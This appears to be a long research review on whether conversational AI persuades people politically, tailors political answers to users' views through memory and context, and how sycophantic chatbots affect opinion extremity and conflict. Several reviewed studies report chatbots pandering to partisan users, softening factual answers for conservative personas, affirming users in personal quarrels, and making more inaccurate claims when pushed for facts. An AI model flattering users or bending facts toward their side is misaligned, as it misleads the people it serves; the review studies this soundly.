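*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) gives the most precise estimate. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political statements. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

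They tried three ways of fitting the model's arguments to the person:

- **Prompting.** They added the participant's first rating, and the participant's written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models further on data that included participants' ratings and reasons, plus nine other facts such as age, gender, ideology and party.
- **Reward modelling.** They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade this particular person most, using all the same information, and sent the reply with the highest score.

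Without personalization, a conversation moved people 8.5 percentage points (pp) toward the model's side. Personalization added 0.43 pp (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% more. None of the three methods added more than 1 pp in any of the experiments.

Tailoring a message makes it more persuasive only if different people respond to different arguments. If the best case for a higher minimum wage is about as convincing to a young renter as to a retired homeowner, tailoring the argument to each of them adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that the differences in which arguments persuade people are small.

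Even without personal data, a model can tailor its replies to what a person types, for example by answering an objection they just raised. The 0.43 pp is therefore the gain from adding personal data to a conversation that already adapts to the person. The gain over a message that is the same for everyone could be larger.

### Facts did more than tailoring

Conversation itself made a bigger difference. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. The researchers report these gains as 41% and 52%, although their published figures give 48% for the first. When they contacted GPT-4o's participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

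The researchers also gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that adapt to the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a nonjudgmental exchange of personal stories.

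Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, personalization added as much persuasion as one or two extra claims. This correlation across strategies held in many conditions, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion.

Under the facts instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A plausible explanation is that a model told to give more facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, strategy,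 training and personalization would move people 15.9 percentage points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

Conversations can shift support for candidates as well as policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), people talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The effects were larger than is typical for video adverts, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people moved toward the candidate they had liked less. Politeness and evidence were associated with persuasion, but anger was not. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

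Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models from four companies on 19,145 people, using the facts instruction from the British experiments. The instruction made the Claude, Gemini and Grok models slightly more persuasive in their first study but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. On immigration, the models won over 20.3% of participants on average without tailoring their messages, compared with 13.5% for a campaign video.

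### Why some studies found large gains

A much larger figure, often cited in discussions of AI microtargeting, comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the debates one side received basic facts about the opponent, such as age or education. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The version published in 2025, with 900 participants, reports 81.2%.

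Odds differ from probabilities, so if 30% of people would move toward a human opponent, 81.7% higher odds means that about 44% would move toward GPT-4.

The figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal facts to human debaters, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of adding the facts. Later papers have often attributed it to the facts alone. For example, *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) describes LLMs as about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponents' demographics. GPT-4 without the facts also did better than humans, but not by a statistically significant margin. The fact that only one of the two results is significant doesn't show that the personal facts helped, because the difference between the results may itself be due to chance.

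Earlier microtargeting studies disagreed too. According to Timm and colleagues, Tappin and colleagues found in 2023 that messages chosen to suit a few demographic traits were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone, while Hackenburg and Margetts found in 2024 that GPT-4's messages were equally persuasive with and without microtargeting.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared tailored and generic messages directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They gave about 3,700 Americans arguments against their own views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Participants read a generic message by GPT-4, read one it had tailored to their survey answers, or had a six-turn conversation with it. Their views moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was reliably better than the generic message.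 The tailoring result is consistent with the 0.43 points found in the British experiments, because Argyle and colleagues could only detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. The conversation result is harder to reconcile with the British one. The British result deserves more weight, because its sample was about twenty times larger and the conversations in the American study were short.

Meta-analysis has not yet settled whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found LLMs and humans about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Only one of its 12 effect sizes involved personalization, and that one came from the debates by Salvi and colleagues.

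*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the large gain could not be reproduced. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's demographics, politics and personal values, but they moved people no more than a neutral text did. A much smaller model, trained on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments, moved people about three times as far with the same personal information. Because every model had that information, the experiment can't show how much the tailoring added, but it does show that a personal profile isn't enough to make a text persuasive. It was also not a strict repeat of the earlier experiment, because participants read texts instead of debating.

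Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive if it is written for the wrong kind of person. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested LLM-written donation appeals in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A chatbot that guesses a user's politics wrongly might lose more persuasiveness than it would have gained from a correct guess.

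Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested tailoring based on physical signals in November 2026. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt its tone. Opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had this data. That equals about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twenty times the gain in the British experiments, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 points. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and this blunter style might explain part of the difference.

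The table shows what each team compared, which explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the AI had about the person | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine personal facts | The same models without them | 0.43 pp on top of 8.5 pp |
| Argyle and colleagues | Survey answers | A generic message from the same model | None detected |
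| Salvi and colleagues | Basic demographic facts | Human debaters | 81.7% higher odds |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Demographics, politics and a personal value | Neutral text | None for GPT-4 |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | The same chatbot without them | 0.57 points out of 7 |

The two large experiments that changed only the personal information found a gain of half a point or none. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model might infer more from the same facts. But the British researchers tried the strongest methods available to them, and personalization still helped less than better prompts or training.

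### Weeks with a familiar assistant

A single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate a personal assistant's influence, because people use their assistants for months and the assistants remember what users tell them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform to test this and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could import their preferences from their old chatbot, and everyone used the new one for four weeks before the experiment began.

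For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This hidden persuasion shifted their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation that openly tried to persuade people, in a survey at the end, shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a ballot measure on the question, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

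The hidden arguments were rare and short. Four in ten people in the group never saw one, and when the chatbot did bring up basic income, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people whose chatbots argued more often were no more persuaded. Participants who trusted the platform shifted their views somewhat more than those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. All groups had the same personalization, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. It does suggest that familiarity doesn't make an assistant's passing remarks especially persuasive.

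*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied personalization over several days, though not on politics. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, a profile based on a survey, or no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized. Researchers who compare a long-used personalized assistant with a new generic one could easily mistake the effects of familiarity for those of personalization.

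### Agreement with a policy is not warmth toward a party

In most of these experiments, the AI argued against what the person already believed. Premise 2 matters for affective polarization because of the opposite case, such as when a Republican who dislikes Democrats asks a chatbot why Democrats are ruining the country and gets an answer that fits his own grievances. The answer can only strengthen what he already feels, and measuring his agreement with a policy would miss most of that effect.

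The finding that tailoring adds little probably doesn't carry over to affective polarization. The effect of tailoring was small because people respond to policy arguments in similar ways. But an attack on Democrats pleases one side and angers the other, so knowing a reader's party could matter a great deal. There is a hint of this in the microtargeting study by Tappin and colleagues. As Velez and colleagues describe it, randomly chosen messages shifted opinion on basic income as well as targeted ones did, but only microtargeting clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy.

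A cue about which side the AI is on also seems to matter more than personal facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. Warning them beforehand that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, a much bigger change than the 5% from personalization. People might trust an AI more if they think it is on their side, but the experiment tested only the warning that it was hostile.

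Feeds already sort content by party, however, and the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's X feeds agreed with their readers' politics. AI would be worse than feeds in this respect only if fitting an attack to one person's particular grievances made it stronger than fitting it to their party. The policy experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the finer details about a person added so little there.

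Other findings are more likely to carry over. A chatbot asked for reasons to dislike the other party can easily supply many claims, and if pressing a model for facts makes it less accurate, pressing it for accusations should too. Effects on opinion also fade, as do gains in warmth toward the other party. Effect sizes don't carry over, because the scales differ and a feeling thermometer can't measure further cooling among the many partisans who already rate the other party at zero.

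A message's tone may matter more than how well it fits the person. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used an LLM to identify the issue each participant cared about most and write arguments against that person's position. Calm arguments didn't harden people's views, even on the issues they cared about most, and sometimes softened them. Only harsh, insulting arguments made people hold their positions more strongly. All of the arguments were tailored, so the difference came from the hostility. The experiments measured how strongly people held their views on an issue, not how they felt about the other party.

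The experiments by Argyle and colleagues come closest to testing whether tailoring affects feelings. They also asked participants whether they respected people who disagreed with them on the issue and thought them reasonable. The generic and tailored messages both shifted people's views on the policy, but neither reliably changed their attitudes toward those who disagreed. Only the conversations about teachers did, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in them. Respect for people who disagree is close to warmth toward the other party, but these messages argued against the reader's side, so we can learn little from the result about messages that flatter that side.

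Kim and colleagues measured feelings toward the parties, but their chatbots received every participant's written opinion, so there was no untailored group for comparison. Wei and colleagues measured mood instead, and sycophancy experiments vary whether the AI agrees with the user, not how closely its messages fit them. A direct test would give partisans the same attack on the other party in two versions, one written for their party in general and one written for them personally, and then ask for a feeling thermometer rating. None of these researchers ran that comparison, so premise 2 remains untested for hostility, though it holds weakly for agreement with policies.

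## Do chatbots fit their political answers to the user?

A partisan who asks an AI about the other party may get an answer that suits their own side, but only if the AI adjusts its answers to the person asking. Premise 3 is that it does. The companies behind the leading chatbots say they aim for the opposite. Vivek reports in Digital Trends that Google says it built Gemini not to favour any ideology, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default.

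Audits show that chatbots' political answers lean toward the user's politics. The lean is small when people ask ChatGPT a plain question and seems to be much larger when they argue with it.

### How a chatbot picks up a user's politics

The conversation itself reveals the most about a user's politics. An LLM bases each reply on everything in the chat so far, so a complaint about "illegal aliens" in one message is a clue for every later answer.

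ChatGPT also carries information from one conversation to the next. Users can describe themselves in a text box called custom instructions, which applies to every chat. A memory feature, on by default, saves notes that users can read and delete. It also draws on past chats, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. OpenAI does not explain how the system chooses what to keep from those chats.

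Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to put political views into ChatGPT's memory. They repeated statements such as "I prioritize gun control over gun rights" up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved nothing. When they gave reasons for supporting abortion rights and answered ChatGPT's follow-up questions, it saved a note after eight messages. It then saved another after a single sentence in support of diversity programmes. For a persona with Republican views, it saved nothing after 11 messages in favour of gun rights. ChatGPT therefore stores political views inconsistently, and users can't easily predict what it will save.

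The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects. The researchers used only three accounts and interpreted the answers by hand, so the test shows that chatbots can fit their answers to the user but not how often they do.

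Account data can also give a chatbot clues about a user's politics. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a chatbot can often see a user's full name, general location and usage data even when memory is off. In the United States, a person's name and location both give some indication of how they are likely to vote.

Ordinary use can also reveal a user's politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for about two weeks as they normally would, mostly for coursework and everyday advice. The researchers then asked two models to guess each student's politics from the conversations. The students judged the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

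### Early tests that stated the user's party

The first audits told the model which party the user supported. In 2023, Lazovich, in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 a background instruction that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to describe 9 presidential candidates, 101 senators and 39 news outlets, 100 times each. Lazovich used software to score how positive each description was. The model described politicians more positively when they belonged to the user's party.

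The answers also differed in which facts they included, although Lazovich had not asked for tailored answers. The most negative description of Donald Trump, written for a Democrat, mentioned his two impeachments and his false statements, while the most positive, written for a Republican, mentioned neither. These were the extremes among hundreds of answers, so the typical difference was smaller. Lazovich describes the results as evidence of affective polarization, but the test scored only the text, and no partisans read it.

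In 2024 Cen, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT ran a much larger test, putting 573 questions in 22 variations to 12 models almost daily from July to November (*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, 2025). Some variations opened with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The test produced 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

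The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. Every model's answers shifted with the user's stated identity. In the initial analysis, Gemini models shifted most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. This method measures how much answers differ but not which side they favour. For example, an answer to a Democrat might differ from the standard one because it explains how to vote in a Democratic primary, which doesn't favour either side.

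Cen and colleagues also found that the answers of several Claude and GPT models without internet access changed abruptly on 3 September 2024 and stayed different. They could not trace the change to any known update. An audit therefore describes a chatbot only at the time of the test, and results from 2023 or 2024 may not apply to current models.

### ChatGPT users' own accounts

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support, so for a more realistic test, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They took part from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections.

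Participants first told the researchers their party, their ideology, how they felt about each party and how they planned to vote. The researchers shared none of this with ChatGPT, so its only information about participants came from their own accounts. A browser extension then sent political questions through each account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the effects of the administration's tariffs and local election news, and some asked for voting advice, such as whom to choose if one cares most about the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

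Two LLMs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each LLM saw all four answers to a question in random order, without knowing which had used memory. Any political slant an LLM has should affect all four of its ratings about equally and largely cancel out in comparisons between them.

The researchers needed two answers per setting because ChatGPT never answers in exactly the same way twice. If an answer with memory scores half a point away from an answer without it, the gap could be due to memory or to chance. Two answers in the same setting show how large the gaps are from chance alone, which the researchers could then subtract:

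effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers without memory

If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers without memory differed by 0.5, memory would account for 0.1 points.

The actual change in slant with memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure does not show the direction of the change, so the researchers compared the change with each participant's party and found that answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own side.

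That shift is very small, about 0.08 points at the same conversion rate, as if one answer in 12 had moved by a full point and the other 11 had not moved. A Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers about 0.17 points further apart because of memory. Few readers would notice that difference in a single answer, though it could recur in every political answer a person reads.

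Some individual changes were much bigger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio concerned about prescription drug costs, the rating was −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so the shift toward the user's side made the answer more balanced. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, and chance may explain part of each change.

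In the Princeton study, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. Judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the project's finding quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). By contrast, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, says chatbots were recommending candidates in the same election. The Princeton study covers only ChatGPT and one set of questions, so other chatbots or more leading questions could well produce more endorsements.

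The Princeton results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change. The results may also understate how much ChatGPT fits its answers to users, because it could still use account data when memory was off and the questions contained few clues about the user.

### When stored information matters

The average could also hide a difference between users whose past chats reveal their politics and users whose chats do not, and Jain and colleagues found one. They asked each model to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, including abortion, taxes and immigration, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views.

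Adding the history made no reliable difference on average, but explanations came closer to the students' views when the model had guessed those views correctly. When the guess was very accurate, explanations scored closer to the students' views than when the model made no guess, by about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

The same researchers tested whether context makes models more flattering, using personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not suggest that the user was at fault in any way in 30% of its answers. With a memory profile, a short summary of the user drawn from their chats, that share rose by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Giving the models the full conversations instead added 12, 2 and 4 points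 respectively. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may have mattered more than the information in it.

According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, four of the five models became more agreeable. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either kind of context, so a chatbot can have a memory without becoming more sycophantic. The researchers could not access commercial chatbots' memory systems, so they built the profiles themselves, and they did not test the profiles on political questions.

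### Partisans who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested how ChatGPT-4o and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, respond when users try to win them over instead of just asking a question. An LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek played the users. It took on five personas, ranging from an anti-establishment progressive to a populist right-wing activist, and argued in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. Each of the 15 combinations of persona and tone ran 100 times.

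The personas never stated their ideology. They argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, with instructions to convince the chatbot. A conversation ended when the persona concluded that it had succeeded or never would. The researchers measured three things:

- **Agreement:** how often the persona concluded that it had convinced the chatbot, and how similar the two sides' messages were.
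- **Confidence in facts:** how sure the chatbot said people can be, from 0 to 100, about statements such as that the 2020 elections were secure.
- **News sources:** which outlets the chatbot recommended.

According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots came to endorse the user's original view in 60–90% of conversations and adapted most to extreme and confrontational personas. The agreement rate is the weakest of the three measures because some of the views were mild or well supported. A chatbot can agree with a liberal that American elections are secure, and with a conservative that people have a right to question official medical claims, without flattering either.

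The chatbots' answers to identical questions after the conversations are better evidence. When the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave centrist and liberal personas a flat "no" more than 85% of the time. It gave the most conservative persona a flat "no" about 60–70% of the time, and otherwise often gave a softer answer, such as that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. Grok showed a similar but smaller difference. Answers on whether vaccines do more harm than good and on the main cause of global warming hardly changed. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt their answers when there is room to hedge, but not when hedging would amount to misinformation.

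The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas. When Grok recommended outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right, it did so to the two conservative personas 95% of the time. ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist sources more widely. It also suggested health-food restaurants to the most left-wing persona about three times as often as to any other.

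Bisbee and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit, because an LLM playing a partisan expresses political views more clearly and consistently than most people do. To check whether the same happens with real users, they analyzed WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that signal a political leaning, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored both the user's and ChatGPT's wording from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which users had asked for a particular political perspective.

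Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. The figure was the same among conversations on the same topic and 0.42 among different conversations by the same user. ChatGPT never answered mainly liberal wording with mainly conservative wording, and it answered mainly conservative wording with mainly liberal wording only a handful of times.

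This is good evidence that ChatGPT mirrors how people talk about politics, but it can repeat someone's words without taking their side. Even a neutral answer to a question about the "death tax" will probably use that phrase. The conversations also date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, and the ChatGPT model in the main experiment, GPT-4o, is well behind the current ones.

### A simulation in which chatbots moderate their users

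*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a March 2026 Financial Times column by Burn-Murdoch, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. He had found earlier that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. He then used the same data, tens of thousands of answers about policy and society, to simulate what happens when people talk to chatbots instead.

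All the chatbots Burn-Murdoch tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled people toward the centre-right, which moved most of them to the right but moderated hardline conservatives. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled about equally hard toward the centre-left. He reports that hardliners on both sides still moved toward the centre, on average, when the chatbots knew their politics.

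James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes the method and criticizes it in UnHerd (2026). The users were LLMs. Burn-Murdoch told half of them what to believe, based on the survey data, and had them all discuss political subjects with the chatbots. He then estimated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose that opinions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and that a conservative at 9 talks with a chatbot whose answer is at 1. The formula puts the new opinion at 7.4. If the chatbot panders and answers at 4, the new opinion is 8.0, which is still more moderate than 9. Under this formula people always move toward the chatbot's answer, so a hardliner becomes more moderate whenever the answer is less extreme than their own view. The simulation provides information about where chatbots' answers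 lie on the political spectrum, but it can't show how people react to them, because the formula doesn't allow for someone becoming more certain after a chatbot agrees with them, or moving further away after it disagrees.

Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch based it on the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the researchers told the models to change people's minds. An ordinary chatbot gets no such instruction and probably has less influence. When Velez and colleagues had an assistant slip occasional arguments into everyday chats for eight weeks, opinions barely moved. But a smaller weight would only shrink the moderating effect, not reverse it.

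He also argues that LLMs are poor stand-ins for people, partly because they tend to be agreeable and seek consensus. This matters less here because the formula uses the simulated user's first opinion and ignores any later change of mind. He is wrong that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, since the column says the result holds after accounting for it. But a simulation may not account for it well enough, given how far the chatbots gave way to the personas in the experiment by Bisbee and colleagues.

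Burn-Murdoch's simulation also measured opinions on policy and society, so it is evidence about ideological polarization and leaves hostility toward the other party untested.

### A small lean on top of a moderate default

Both results can hold, because a chatbot can lean toward each user and still be more moderate than most partisans. For example, if ChatGPT's answer would score 0 on the Princeton scale without memory, and memory moves it 0.08 points toward the user, a Republican whose own view scores +2 would read an answer at +0.08, which is far more moderate than their own view. Only people already close to the centre could get an answer more partisan than they are, and the difference would be tiny.

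Even when a chatbot gives way to a user, its answer may remain well short of the user's position. The populist persona believed that the electoral system was vulnerable to manipulation. An answer that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud still contradicts much of what such a user suspects, but it is a weaker denial than a liberal would get. The two sides then read different versions of the same fact, although each version is more moderate than what many partisans believe.

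Companies may have commercial reasons to keep the default moderate, and that default matters more for hostility than the small lean does. An answer can favour the Republican candidate by dwelling on her record without attacking Democrats. The Princeton researchers found no substantial difference in tone between answers with and without memory. By contrast, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm selected tweets that were clearly more hostile to political opponents than those in the chronological feed. Premise 3 therefore holds for what chatbots emphasize and how firmly they state contested facts, but there is little sign that current chatbots add hostility unprompted. These audits did not test what chatbots write for users who ask for an attack on the other party.

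## What does agreeable or partisan AI content do to feelings about the other side?

Current chatbots rarely add hostility unprompted, but a user can ask for a one-sided answer, and a company could build a chatbot that always gives one. Premise 4 is that such content makes people colder toward the other party. In experiments, chatbots instructed to agree with people made their political opinions a little more extreme and more certain. Few researchers have also measured how participants feel about the other side, and those who have did not find that AI content made participants more hostile.

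### Agreeable chatbots and political opinions

The main experiments on political sycophancy come from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, and involved 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up in one of four ways:

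- **Sycophantic:** it validated the person's view on gun control.
- **Disagreeable:** it questioned that view and introduced other perspectives.
- **Unprompted:** it discussed gun control without special instructions.
- **Control:** it talked about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control and how certain they were before and after the conversation. A second experiment with 1,019 people used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

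Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's opinions, meaning their distance from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while a disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. If one person rates gun control at 80 out of 100 and another at 20, the sycophantic chatbot would move each about 2.7 points further from the middle, widening the gap between them from 60 points to about 65.

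The unprompted chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. The effects therefore come from chatbots told to agree, and an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT may not have them.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested which part of sycophancy changes opinions. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, and the others only validated or disagreed. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that never flatters the user could therefore still make opinions more extreme by choosing facts that suit them.

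*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Researchers gave people AI search results that were for or against the system, in a neutral or flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect.

The results from Rathje and colleagues are evidence about ideological polarization, not hostility. The outcomes they list in their abstract do not include warmth toward the other party.

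### Do people allow for the slant?

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that one-sided facts can make people more certain even if they reason well. An agreeable chatbot selects examples that fit what the user already believes. If the user mistakes them for a fair sample, each one seems like new evidence.

Suppose that a Republican thinks there is a 60% chance that most Democratic politicians are corrupt, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He asks a chatbot for examples and gets three scandals. If he thinks that each scandal is twice as likely to turn up if he is right, he multiplies his odds by two three times:

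1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a 92% chance. But the chatbot looked for scandals because he asked for them, and it could have found three in any large party, so the scandals should not have changed his mind at all.

Batista and Griffiths tested the effects of agreeable chatbots on 557 people, using a non-political number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three were even. When a computer supplied random sequences that fit the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, 5.9% did, and confidence in that group grew about as much as it did among people whose chatbot was instructed to be agreeable.

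In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others talked with a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet among people who talked with it, those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who decided alone.

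Making the chatbot more sycophantic meant it brought people together less, but it still did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts in the answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

The two accounts disagree about whether users notice the slant. In politics many may not, since people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Partisans also have a side to defend, unlike someone choosing an investment. But the unprompted chatbot did not make opinions more extreme, which fits the more hopeful account. Neither account covers hostility, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices and Batista and Griffiths measured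 answers to a puzzle.

### Agreement in personal quarrels

Research on personal advice is more relevant to hostility because it looks at how people treat someone they are in conflict with. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who either read AI answers about a made-up conflict or discussed one of their own with a chatbot.

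A single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The Decoder reports that, compared with people who used a non-sycophantic chatbot, their conviction was 43 to 62% higher in made-up scenarios and 25% higher in live conversations, while their willingness to apologize or help resolve the conflict was 10 to 28% lower. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had used the non-sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. Stanford University (2026), where the researchers work, adds that users became less empathetic.

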